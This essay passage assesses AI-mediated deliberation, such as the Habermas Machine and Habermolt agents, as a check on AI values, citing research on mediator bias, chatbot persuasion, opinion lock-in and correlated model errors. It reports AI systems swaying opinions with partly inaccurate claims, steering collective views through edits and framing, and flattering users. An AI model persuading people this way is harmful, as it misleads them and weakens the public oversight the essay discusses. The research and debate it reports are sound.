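Participants preferred the statements revised after the critique round to the first ones, even when the researchers accounted for the extra time and effort that people had put in. The critique round matters for faithfulness because it lets members say that a text has misrepresented them, which ordinary opinion surveys don't allow.

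Participants in the experiments also stated their positions before and after deliberating, and groups were less divided afterwards. Other participants saw one another's opinions without a mediator, and their views did not converge. The group statement must therefore have contributed something beyond the opinions themselves. It may have made shared reasons easier to see or nudged people toward a position.

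The shifts were small. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025) reports a talk in which Tessler said that deeply entrenched issues were largely unaffected. This is partly reassuring, because the machine did not seem to change people's firm convictions. But people may have much weaker convictions about how an AI system should behave, and a mediator could influence those more.

The researchers also tested whether the machine favored the majority by comparing the meaning of each group statement with the opinions of the majority and the minority. In the first round, the statements reflected the two sides roughly in proportion to their size, so a lone dissenter in a group of five would receive about a fifth of the weight. After the critiques, the machine gave minorities more than their proportional share. This may be because dissenters have more to criticize and so supply more of the material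 for the revision.

Whether this extra weight is faithful depends on the purpose of the group statement. A newspaper reporting the balance of opinion should represent views in proportion, while a group seeking a text that everyone can live with has good reason to concentrate on its objectors. But a reader who sees only the final text can't tell whether the group had four supporters and one reluctant critic or one supporter and four critics.

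Finally, the team organized a virtual citizens' assembly with a sample that mirrored the British population, recruited with the help of the Sortition Foundation, which promotes selection by lot. The earlier findings held up, and on some topics the separate groups' views moved in the same direction. Participants in the study often reported learning about the issue and about other people's views. They usually felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

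The assembly resembled a conventional one mainly in how it chose its members. Habermas Machine participants write and vote privately and never talk to each other directly, which mediators call a caucus format. This can encourage honesty, because nobody has to defend an unpopular view in front of others, but it gives up the trust and empathy that can develop when people meet in person. Tessler accepted at the talk that the method is "minimally deliberative". Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects on philosophical grounds that it confines citizens to producing and rating opinions.

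### The test for bias in the mediator

Separate groups moving in the same direction could be a sign of good deliberation. If the better arguments are on one side, groups that consider them carefully should tend to reach similar conclusions. But the groups also had the same mediator, and a biased mediator could produce the same pattern. Participants' reports that they felt no pressure don't rule this out, because people who think a slanted summary is fair won't feel pressured by it.

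Tessler and colleagues therefore tested whether bias in the machine's statements could explain the changes of opinion. They used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. For each question, they took the difference between the embeddings of two opposite answers, such as "Voting should be compulsory" and "Voting should not be compulsory". This gave them a scale running from one answer to the other.

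They could then place both the members' opinions and the group statement on this scale. Most statements fell between the opinions they were based on, as one would expect of a compromise. To test for harmful bias, the researchers checked whether bias in the statements was related to changes in participants' beliefs. If the statements' bias had swayed people, groups with more biased statements should have shifted further in the direction of that bias. The researchers found no statistical relationship.

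This result is evidence against the simplest form of steering, in which the mediator's statements favor yes or no and the group's views shift the same way. It is less informative about weak effects, because both measurements are noisy. Suppose the true correlation between bias and belief change were 0.3, and half of the variation in each measurement were noise. The observed correlation would then be only 0.15 on average. A study of this size might detect that, but it could miss a weaker one. Even a weak bias would matter in a mediator that handles thousands of groups, because it would push all of them the same way, whereas the biases of many human mediators would partly cancel out.

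A scale from yes to no also can't show whether the mediator has introduced a new idea. In an example session that the explainer reproduces from the study's supplementary materials, a group discussed compulsory voting. The machine's statement proposed that the government should encourage turnout without coercion, an idea none of the members had suggested. At the end of the session, four of the five members agreed that the government should not fine people for failing to vote. The proposal may have been a sensible way to reconcile their views, and it may not have caused the agreement. But the test could not detect that the idea came from the mediator, because the scale measures only how far a text leans for or against compulsory voting.

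The embeddings also come from a model, which is another weakness. If that model and the mediator were trained on similar text, the same wording may register as moderate in both. A statement that leans toward the outlook of that text could then look balanced. The explainer calls the analysis "pretty ad hoc", but credits the team for looking for ways to demonstrate neutrality.

The researchers tested only for whatever bias this mediator already had on these questions. They did not compare groups whose mediators had deliberately different leanings. If the mediator was nearly neutral about speed limits and junk food, the result is weak evidence of what a biased mediator would do. A mediator might also be neutral on such subjects but less so on the questions where neutrality matters most for a check on AI values, such as whether AI companies should face stricter rules or whether a chatbot should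 voice moral opinions.

### What a fair mediator needs

In their 2026 article, Tessler and colleagues accept that designing a system to be fair doesn't guarantee that it will be. They set out what each part of the Habermas Machine would have to do, and the election on the voting age shows why every part matters.

The vote count is the easiest part to make fair, since anyone can inspect the rule and argue about it. A community that wanted to protect minorities could choose a rule that gives them more weight. But the count uses predicted rankings, which can be wrong. Suppose the reward model wrongly predicts Cleo's order as A, B, C instead of B, A, C. With that one error, A would beat both B and C by 2 to 1, and Ana's favorite would win instead of the compromise, B.

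Fairness therefore requires the predictions to be equally accurate for everyone. But language models can be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or in other languages. People who find it hard to put their views into words face a similar disadvantage. Tessler and colleagues recommend training on data from a wide range of people and accounting for the model's uncertainty when counting votes. They also suggest that the system could ask members to clarify their opinions, or show them its predictions and let them correct mistakes.

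The last suggestion would do the most for an independent check, because it gives each person the final word on their own view. It also takes time, since correcting a predicted ranking of 16 statements means reading all 16, which is much of the work the machine was supposed to save.

The candidate statements need to be fair as well. If the generative model had never written statement B, the election would have been between A and C, and A would have won by 2 to 1. Every vote would have been honest and every prediction correct, but the group would have missed the compromise. The 2024 version of the machine had no special mechanism for producing a representative range of candidates beyond preventing exact duplicates. Tessler and colleagues say the candidates should ideally reflect the balance of opinion in the group while exploring different framings and compromises.

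Outsiders would still find the process hard to verify. Ovadya and colleagues, in assessing the Habermas Machine, note that its steps are easy to understand but that non-participants can't easily audit how it weighs opinions. The final statement also doesn't show which members supported or opposed which parts. A developer could publish the opinions, the candidates and the predicted rankings so critics could rerun the election and look for statements that should have been on the ballot. But this would sacrifice some of the privacy that encourages people to be frank.

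Participants may also try to exploit the system. The machine is designed on the assumption that people state their views sincerely, and Ovadya and colleagues warn that someone with a very extreme opinion might have more influence than other participants. The 2026 article adds that people could learn to manipulate the result through repeated use. Participants in the experiments had little reason to try, because nothing depended on the outcome. An AI company or advocacy group would have a reason if an assembly's verdict could change the rules for AI systems.

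The evidence is also harder to interpret because the underlying model, DeepMind's Chinchilla, dates from 2022. Current models are far more capable and would probably write clearer statements and follow complicated opinions better. But greater general ability did not guarantee better predictions. In the 2024 study, the reward model had only 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), yet it predicted people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's leading models. The reward model had learned from people's rankings of group statements, while Gemini had received only instructions.

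A team could now build a similar mediator by instructing a commercial chatbot, an option that Tessler and colleagues mention. This would be cheaper, but the findings on bias would not apply to it. A chatbot that writes better may also be more persuasive, and the company's training would have shaped the kinds of compromise it presents as reasonable.

### From five people to thousands

The experiments involved groups of about five, so they provide little direct evidence on participation, the part of Fishkin's trilemma that AI seems most able to help with. Technical limits on length are much less of an obstacle than they were, because the amount of text that leading models could read at once grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025. Checking the result is harder. A member of a group of five can read every opinion and see whether the statement is fair, but nobody can easily do that with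 a thousand opinions. The model might include views that no participant expressed, or win wide approval with a short, bland text that has little content.

Tessler and colleagues propose dividing large groups into smaller ones. A thousand residents could form 100 virtual tables of ten people. The machine would produce a statement for each table, combine those statements ten at a time, and then combine the ten results. Residents could inspect the statements at each level to find where something went wrong.

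Such a system might lose minority views, depending on who sits where. Suppose 100 of the residents share an unusual concern. If they sit one to a table, only one person in ten at each table would raise it. A mediator could reasonably leave it out every time, and it would not reach the second level even though a tenth of the residents share it. If the same 100 people filled ten tables, they would produce ten statements about it. Critiques at the table level would help only if the mediator kept dissenting points in the text it passed upward.

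A later project goes further to increase participation by not requiring people to be present at all. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an AI agent interviews a user and then deliberates on the user's behalf. The agents write opinions, propose group statements and rank them, and the Schulze method picks the winner. Users can inspect and change anything their agent has done. Michiel Bakker, who worked on both of DeepMind's systems, is a co-author.

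The early results suggest that views become less distinct when a model writes the opinions as well as the group statement. The average similarity between opinions within a deliberation was 0.745 when agents wrote them from general knowledge of a user, compared with 0.649 when the opinions followed an interview on the specific topic. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same phrase. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar to one another, at 0.747.

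Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who agree to an interview may differ from those who don't. Similarity is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because people sometimes do hold similar views. Still, Low and colleagues think the pattern suggests that a model's default view of a topic may replace the user's. The Habermas Machine avoided this problem by having members write their opinions themselves.

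## The argument that the check becomes circular

Having people write their own opinions keeps a model's default views out of a deliberation only if the people have not already picked up those views elsewhere. This worry leads to a general argument against using AI-assisted deliberation to check the values of AI.

A carpenter whose tape measure has lost its first centimeter will cut every board a centimeter short. Measuring the boards again with the same tape will show that they are all the right length. More careful measuring won't help, and neither will measuring more boards. A deliberation shaped by AI may be in the same position:

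1. A check can detect a fault only if its own standard of comparison does not contain that fault.
2. In a deliberation, the standard is the members' judgment, as expressed in the texts they approve.
3. AI systems shape this judgment and these texts, and pass on their own faults in doing so.
4. A deliberation therefore cannot detect the faults in AI systems' values.

The conclusion follows if AI systems pass on all their faults in full, so most of the dispute is about the third premise.

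Faults in AI systems can reach an assembly's verdict by four routes: the participants' earlier conversations with chatbots, the briefing material, the mediation and the drafting of the results. Suppose that when users ask for help with a problem involving someone else, such as a coworker or a former partner, the advice chatbots give never accounts for that person's privacy. The members of an assembly have had such advice for years, and few of them think it lacks anything. A model drafts their briefing, which covers accuracy, safety, cost and bias but not privacy. One member complains that a friend told a chatbot about the member's illness, but the AI facilitator's recap mentions only a concern about "privacy". Finally, a model drafts a recommendation that chatbots should protect their users' privacy. Almost everyone votes for it, although it does nothing for the people whom users discuss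 with chatbots.

Nobody in this example lies, and each text would probably pass an ordinary review. Members can correct a sentence that misstates their view, but they are less likely to notice that a consideration never came up.

Organizers can close the last three routes by keeping AI out of the process, but they can't close the first, because an assembly that mirrors the population also mirrors its use of chatbots. Inviting more people doesn't remove that influence. If the public is evenly split on a proposal, support in a random sample of 150 people will typically be off by about 4 percentage points, and in a sample of 15,000 by about 0.4 points. But if chatbots have already shifted public support by 5 points, both samples will include the full 5-point shift.

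### How much chatbots change people's opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) reports the largest experiments on this question. In them, 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 language models, which the researchers had told to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The average effect was 9.4 points compared with a control group. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. About 40 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

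The models persuaded people mainly by giving them information. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive, while tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Both findings support the circularity argument. People who change their minds because of new information probably feel that they have learned something rather than been influenced. And if a model can persuade without tailoring, it can push a whole population in the same direction with the same arguments, so the errors won't cancel out when an assembly votes.

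Much of the information was wrong, however. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

Newer experiments suggest that the effect of a single conversation mostly wears off. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuaders, including championship debaters and professional canvassers. AI was more persuasive than all of them and beat the debaters by 4.6 points. When the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect reliably.

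A single conversation months earlier would therefore make little difference to an assembly's verdict. But regular users have many conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repetition sustains or compounds the effect. They also found that people are poor at noticing bad information. There was almost no correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

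Most people don't talk to chatbots that someone has told to persuade them. The closest evidence on ordinary use is a *PNAS Nexus* study of history summaries. According to Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), the summaries that popular chatbots write in response to simple questions about historical events can shift readers' social and political opinions, although nobody intended them to. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, adds that this can happen even when the summaries are factually accurate.

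Framing alone may be enough to change people's choices. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people decided how to change US defense spending while talking to a chatbot. Those whose chatbot framed the issue in terms of particular values made significantly different choices from those with a neutral chatbot. A briefing could have the same effect, since its writer has to choose which values to use in framing an issue.

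These experiments show that the first route exists. They dealt mostly with ordinary political questions, so they don't measure how much chatbots have shaped people's views on how chatbots should behave.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Models also learn from the people they influence. Under the lock-in hypothesis of Qiu and colleagues, this feedback loop will entrench certain beliefs until the alternatives fade and new evidence can hardly change them. If so, public deliberation would become a less independent check on AI values over time. An assembly's verdict could become part of the loop if a company used it to train the next model.

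In their mathematical model, the group goes wrong once (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ exceeds 1. When the AI expresses confidence in a claim, N − 1 users each give that confidence the weight λ₂. The AI then gives the weight λ₁ to what it hears back from each user, so one unit of confidence returns as (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. If this number is 1.1, that unit has grown to about 117 units after 50 round trips. New observations accumulate much more slowly, so the earliest ones dominate, along with their errors.

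The formula seems to make lock-in almost certain for a chatbot with millions of users if λ₁ stays the same as N grows. But Qiu and colleagues accept that people tend to trust each source less as a group gets larger. If an AI divided a total weight of 1 equally among its users, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and the condition for lock-in would reduce to λ₂ > 1, meaning that users would have to trust the AI more than they trust themselves.

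The researchers also ran a simulation in which a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The simulated people started with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, the authority read everyone's beliefs and announced a summary, and the others updated their beliefs. On all four topics, the group converged near one extreme. In one case, the average moved from about the middle of the scale to around 0.9 out of 1. However, the same model played every part, and its instructions specified how much to trust the authority, so the convergence may reflect how GPT-4.1 Nano follows instructions more than how people form beliefs.

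For real-world evidence, they used WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over a year. They arranged the concepts in users' messages as a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. They then measured the diversity of concepts by the average size of the smallest branch that holds two concepts picked at random. Their main analysis covered the 2.5 percent of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

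They expected diversity to fall over time, and to fall faster after the site switched to a new version of a model, because the new version had learned from more recent human data. The evidence for the first prediction was mixed, since diversity fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The evidence for the second was stronger, since the trend turned downward at all three version changes they could study. Among individual heavy users, all six measures suggested lower diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant, and the main measure was not one of them.

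Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Something else might have changed at the same time. The measure also covers the topics people write to chatbots about, which aren't the same as their beliefs. A person could start using GPT-4 only for work emails without changing any of their political opinions. The hypothesis describes how AI and the public could come to share an error, but the data don't show that they have.

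### Whether another company's model is a second opinion

Organizers might try to avoid the circularity by using one company's model to mediate a deliberation about another's. This helps less if the two models are similar, because the mediating model may share the flaws that the deliberation is meant to find.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, many of them for creative writing. They used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were, and average similarity between pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81. The researchers warn that combining several models may not add real diversity.

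These numbers are less striking against a better baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that two answers to the same request typically score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic, a length and a style. Models that disagree would therefore be expected to score near the lower end of the range between models. Some excess similarity remained, but that comparison used repeated answers from the same model. In the paper's own test, 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI compared time to a river in 80.5 percent of their metaphors, but people have made that comparison since antiquity.

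Nobody knows whether people's answers would be more varied, because neither team had a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues ran into the problem that the circularity argument describes when they collected a small set of answers from people online for their check on AI. They suspected that language models had written most of the answers, so they left them out.

Moral judgments matter more here than metaphors. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, five American and five Chinese, 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit. Each answer to a dilemma expressed a different value, such as security or tradition, and the researchers counted how often each model chose each value. The resulting profiles were nearly identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models. Among 47 people, the correlations ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

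The contrast is partly due to the method, because each person answered only about 110 questions, so chance affected the human profiles more. Two models can also have the same overall profile and still choose differently in particular cases. The average human profile correlated with the average model profile at 0.99, so the models may be alike because they have all learned what people typically choose. In that case, a second model would repeat the average person's view rather than an error that the companies share, but it would still be a poor source of minority views.

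Models also seem to share moral reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), people and models judged 500 short moral cases. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agreed on 91 percent of verdicts on average, while the human annotators agreed on 88 percent. The gap was wider when people and models had to say which moral principles made an action wrong. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, the overlap was 0.69 among the three models, 0.42 among the people and 0.35 between people and models. There were only five annotators, so the human figures may not be typical. Still, if one company's model drafted a recommendation with reasons that the members didn't share, another company's model might well approve of those reasons.

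*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, especially if both were accurate overall. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions they both missed. These were benchmark questions, not questions of value. However, in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) found that models from five families showed largely similar biases when editing people's posts on contested topics. They also used a network model to show how such biases could spread.

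The main evidence on the other side comes from *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025). Kirgis tested models with a survey based on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory of the basic kinds of moral concern. The models differed from one another and from a representative human sample, and the differences grew as models became more capable. The type of test may explain some of the conflict, because the models in *Knowing But Not Doing* also differed more in their answers to a questionnaire about their values than in their choices in the dilemmas.

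Another company's model could catch a fault that comes from one company's rules or training choices, but it is much less likely to catch one that comes from the text and methods that most companies share.

### How far the argument holds

An assembly can depend on AI to varying degrees, not just completely or not at all, as the circularity argument implies. Suppose 70 percent of an assembly would have rejected some behavior of a chatbot, but conversations with chatbots persuaded 10 percent of the members to accept it. The assembly still rejects the behavior, with 60 percent. If only 55 percent would have rejected it, the same influence reduces that to 45 percent and reverses the verdict. A partly dependent check can therefore detect large faults while missing small ones, and one can calculate how much dependence would reverse a verdict.

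The results of OpenAI's consultation also contradicted the company's position on tailored political content, even though language models did much of the work in the consultation. This refutes the strongest version of the conclusion, that an AI-assisted process can never contradict the AI's developer. But it doesn't show whether there were faults that participants failed to notice.

If inheriting a standard made it useless for criticism, the argument would also rule out most moral criticism of one's own society. People get most of their moral views from the society they grow up in, yet slave-owning societies produced abolitionists, who could appeal to principles their society already professed and to the testimony of enslaved people. In the same way, someone who learned from a chatbot to care about fairness could still object that the chatbot treats some users unfairly.

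Removing AI would not make the process neutral either. Human persuaders also changed people's opinions in the 2026 experiments, though only about half as much as AI did, and a facilitator or briefing author can persuade without meaning to. Facilitators and briefing authors may also lean the same way if most of them have similar education and jobs. But this would hide the AI's faults only if they leaned the same way as the AI, which is more likely if they use chatbots to prepare.

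The argument is therefore stronger for some faults than for others. People can tell from their own experience that a chatbot refused to answer an urgent medical question or insulted their religion, and that evidence did not come from the AI. Faults are harder to notice when they feel like good service, as flattery does, or when they harm someone outside the conversation, such as a coworker whose privacy the chatbot ignored. An assembly is least likely to detect these faults on its own, especially if its members have all grown used to them.

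## The objection that AI mediation is a shortcut around citizens' reasoning

The circularity argument would not apply to an AI mediator that had no faults to pass on, but another objection would. It draws on the political philosopher Cristina Lafont, whose book *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) criticizes proposals to let small groups decide for everyone else. Lafont argues that people should be able to accept the rules they live under for reasons they understand. If an assembly reaches a conclusion and a model words it, the rest of the public may have no part in the reasoning, however good the conclusion is.

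### What Lafont means by a shortcut

In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017), Lafont argues that because citizens force laws on one another, they owe each other reasons that everyone can reasonably accept. Even when a policy is right, the people who have to obey it must be able to see why, or they will experience it as imposed by others.

Unlike scientists, who can ignore a view disproved long ago, a political majority can't ignore a minority that has to live with the result. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont illustrates the point with a mother who forbids her son to text while driving. Even if she is sure he's wrong, she owes him an explanation that takes his concerns seriously, so that he can come to agree rather than merely obey. If she forbade a vegan diet instead, the same conversation might end with her son changing her mind.

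Lafont calls a shortcut anti-democratic if it bypasses deliberation among citizens and expects them to defer blindly to other people's decisions. She finds this fault in three theories of democracy. Deep pluralists think political disagreement goes too deep for argument to settle, so citizens should accept whatever the majority decides. Defenders of epistocracy would give more power to experts, and defenders of lottocracy would give it to citizens chosen by lot. All three theories can seem to offer better results in less time. In *The Crisis of Democracy*, an interview with 3:16 AM, Lafont answers that a political community can't be better than its members, so it gains nothing by leaving some of them behind.

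People defer blindly when they accept someone else's decision with no reason to expect that they would make the same one given enough information and thought. Lafont's example is a voter who picks candidates by tossing a coin. Someone who knows nothing about pensions but follows a party that shares her values isn't deferring blindly, because she has reason to expect a decision she would agree with, and Lafont accepts this kind of informational shortcut. But someone who follows a panel only because it is likely to be right is deferring blindly, since its decisions might conflict with her values.

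Deference can still be blind when citizens choose it freely. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge seems to assume that it isn't blind as long as citizens authorize an institution and can withdraw their consent. Lafont replies that, by that standard, people who handed every decision to a dictator would live in a democracy as long as they could change their minds later.

### Why a mini-public's verdict does not bind everyone else

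Supporters of mini-publics say that learning and discussion filter out uninformed opinions, and that selection by lot makes the members representative of the population. Lafont argues that neither claim justifies giving a mini-public the power to decide.

If the filter is what matters, the members don't need to resemble the population. Organizers might get better decisions by adding foreign experts or by excluding people likely to be biased, as courts do in jury selection. With AI, this reasoning can lead to leaving people out altogether. Revel and Pénigaud mention proposals to simulate citizens' assemblies and use the results to align powerful AI systems with human values. A simulated assembly might someday give better answers than a real one, but no citizen would have taken part in reaching them.

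A mini-public that mirrors a divided public must include people with opposing values. If it splits 65 to 35, the majority can't share everyone's values. Lafont concludes that outsiders who trust the members for being like them have no more reason to expect to agree with the majority than with the minority.

This conclusion seems too strong. If the mirror is accurate, a randomly chosen outsider who had deliberated would side with the majority about 65 percent of the time. Lafont accepts a similar argument from the philosopher Robert Goodin, based on a proof that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives people their way more often than any other rule. Lafont agrees that deferring for this reason would not be blind. However, the 65 percent is an average, and some groups may differ greatly from it. Suppose a tenth of the population belongs to a religious community in which only 10 percent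 would support the proposal. Its members have good reason to expect that they would disagree with the majority.

Deference can also distort what a vote shows. Lafont imagines a recommendation that would have received 65 percent of the vote but gets 80 percent because people with no view of their own follow the mini-public. This would require about 43 of every 100 voters to be followers, with the rest splitting 65 to 35. Opponents would seem to face a much larger majority than they do. A company could cite a similarly inflated vote as proof that the public had endorsed its model's values.

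Finally, knowing that a decision is probably right doesn't tell people what else follows from it. Lafont discusses the gene editing of human embryos, which someone might accept because they think it is harmless or because they think its benefits outweigh its risks. Each reason has different consequences for that person's other beliefs. The same is true of rules for AI. Suppose an assembly decides that chatbots should refuse to grade school essays. If the reason is that chatbots make mistakes, the rule should lapse once they grade accurately. But if the reason is that students deserve a human reader, the rule should stay however accurately chatbots grade, and it might extend to job applications.

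In *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy*, Lafont calls this kind of estrangement political alienation. It can occur even if power is perfectly equal, for example if many randomly selected groups take turns deciding. Citizens can't identify with even a very good decision if they can't tell whether they could reasonably endorse the reasons for it.

### The uses of mini-publics that Lafont accepts

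Lafont nevertheless thinks mini-publics can be valuable and compares them to newspapers, which improve public debate even though most citizens don't write for them. Social movements could use a mini-public's recommendation to contest a policy that most people accept. Before a referendum, a mini-public could explain what is at stake and set out the main reasons on each side. It could also study a new or uncertain issue and help the public form a view on it, which Lafont calls an anticipatory use. Many questions about AI values seem to fit this description.

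Lafont also endorses Ronald van Crombrugge's plan for assemblies that citizens initiate. Citizens would choose the proposals, and an assembly would decide which ones to recommend to parliament. The assembly could stop a proposal, which gives it some real power, but Lafont objects only to power that bypasses the citizenry. Politicians may be less willing to share power. The Flemish Parliament voted down a bill for a citizens' assembly even though conditions were quite favorable.

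An assembly can help other citizens make up their own minds only if it publishes its reasons along with its verdict. A model that reduced the assembly's work to a one-sentence recommendation could leave out the reasons those citizens need, even if every member approved of the sentence.

### From the mini-public to the mediator

Lafont's argument concerns citizens who defer to a mini-public. Lafont's work on digital technology, *La democracia deliberativa tras la transformación digital de la esfera pública* (2023), is about the digital public sphere and the need for well-informed, inclusive debate. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) extend Lafont's argument to AI-assisted deliberation, describing technological fixes for deliberation as another shortcut.

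The extension adds a second act of deference. Suppose a model drafts the statement "Chatbots should not grade school essays because they make too many mistakes" for the assembly on essay grading, and 120 of the 150 members vote for it. Many of them care more about students having a human reader than about mistakes, but vote yes because they agree with the rule. A company then adopts the rule and presents it as the public's view.

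The public has deferred to 120 people who may not share its values, which is the problem Lafont describes, and those people have deferred to a model on the reason for their decision. Two years later, the company finds that its chatbot makes fewer mistakes than teachers. It drops the rule, citing the assembly's statement. Members who wanted a human reader would be surprised, and the public would never learn that those members had a different reason.

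Members of the assembly defer less blindly than the public does. They read the draft before voting, and a system such as the Habermas Machine selects statements by predicting how each member would rank them, so members have some reason to expect a text that suits them. People outside the assembly don't have that reason, because the system never tried to predict their views. For members, then, the mediator may be an informational shortcut of the kind that Lafont accepts.

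AI agents that deliberate on a user's behalf complicate this objection further. Low and colleagues argue that AI mediators speed up the mediator's work but leave participants with just as much to read and write. Their agents do the reading and writing too. An agent that has interviewed someone may predict that person's decisions better than the majority of an assembly would, so relying on it need not be blind in Lafont's sense. But a user who looks only at the result still won't know which arguments prevailed, or why.

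It is also unclear how far a theory of law applies to AI companies, since a company that changes its chatbot's behavior isn't passing a law. Lafont's demand for justification applies most clearly if a government makes an assembly's verdict binding. But it has some force against companies too, if Ovadya and colleagues are right that AI systems affect people who can't easily avoid them.

### Critics of the Habermas Machine

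DeepMind named its mediator after Habermas, but critics of the mediator argue that it departs from his ideas. In *Commentary on, Cristina Lafont, Democracy Without Shortcuts* (2020), Habermas calls Lafont's book a "powerful reconstruction" of participatory deliberative democracy.

Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus-generating machine produces, whether it includes people with different moral views, and what idea of rationality it assumes. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, reads Volpe as defending communicative autonomy, which people lack if they can't contest how a system represents them.

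Palomo Hernández explains that, for Habermas, people in a genuine discussion are open to reaching agreement, since otherwise they would only be trying to impose their positions. But Habermas also calls consensus "unattainable" and treats every decision as open to later challenge, so a discussion that ends in disagreement hasn't failed. The Habermas Machine always ends with a group statement, so it can't conclude that the members' positions are irreconcilable. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* adds that the machine's designers treated convergence as evidence of success and so decided in advance that consensus was the goal.

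This matters less if members rate the final statement and organizers publish the ratings, because outsiders can then see whether half the group disliked it.

Another criticism concerns how the questions were chosen. The designers wrote sample questions, and a language model imitated them to write more. Palomo Hernández notes that the samples included whether horoscopes are good for people to read and whether to "further" increase corporate taxes. The word "further" may suggest that taxes have already risen a lot. A model that imitates past controversies is also unlikely to question what everyone takes for granted, so in a check on AI values it could miss the faults that users have grown used to. Palomo Hernández accepts that participants could choose the questions themselves, so this objection applies more to the experiments than to the machine.

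The criticism of the participants' role is harder to answer. Participants only write and rate texts in private, so they never have to defend a view to someone who rejects it, unlike the mother in Lafont's example. Palomo Hernández calls the participant a "political patient" and argues that changes of opinion can't come from argument among peers. This goes too far, because participants give reasons in their opinions and the group statement may include those reasons. But a participant can't ask the person who gave a reason what they meant.

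Palomo Hernández also calls the machine's idea of fairness utilitarian, because the machine selects statements that maximize the group's predicted agreement. That label fits the 2022 system better than the later one, which counts rankings. The broader complaint applies to both systems: they use people's preferences to find an acceptable text, while deliberation should also help people decide what to prefer.

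Oleart and Palomo Hernández object to mini-publics as well as to AI. As Zaghouani summarizes their argument, faith in technological solutions depoliticizes deliberation and removes intermediaries from it. These include parties, trade unions and social movements, through which people with little individual power can act together. A mini-public brings people in as individuals, and AI can let more of them take part without making any group stronger.

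To check an AI system's values, a union of call-center workers can collect complaints about a chatbot and press the company for years, whereas a citizens' assembly disbands after deliberating. But unions and parties have interests of their own and mainly represent those who join them, so selection by lot is a way to hear from everyone else.

### Replies from defenders of AI-assisted deliberation

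A draft does not bypass people's reasoning if they can criticize it in detail. Human committees also often start from one person's draft. The DeepMind experiments included a round in which participants critiqued a draft, although the same mediator wrote both texts they finally chose between.

Zaghouani would give members more control by letting them challenge any clause that misrepresents them, requiring each draft to list the conflicts of values it leaves unresolved, and giving people a veto over the result. In the essay example, the draft would have to include the members' disagreement about why chatbots shouldn't grade.

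Hélène Landemore replies that AI could let far more people deliberate. Palomo Hernández reports that she would "let go the ideal of all minds engaged in one common deliberation" and accept an approximation. This could be massive online deliberation or many rotating mini-publics.

Rotation on this scale would be hard without AI. In a country with 50 million adults, it would take about 333,000 assemblies of 150 people for everyone to take part once, or about 46 new assemblies a day for 20 years. Everyone would gain experience of deliberation, but if each assembly took a different issue, 150 people would still decide each issue for everyone else. Lafont's point about alienation applies directly to rotating groups.

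Massive online deliberation could avoid this problem by letting everyone consider the same question. But nobody could read what millions of others had written, so participants would depend heavily on a mediator to tell them what others had said. Including more people therefore weakens Lafont's own objection but strengthens its extension to AI.

Other defenders doubt that mass participation is realistic. James Fishkin regards mini-publics as a second-best strategy for societies in which most people won't deliberate well. Lafont replies that a second-best strategy should still lead toward the same goal, and that citizens don't come closer to governing themselves by deferring to a few people. This is persuasive about self-government, but organizers may aim only to improve on rules that companies write alone, and an assembly could do that without making the public self-governing.

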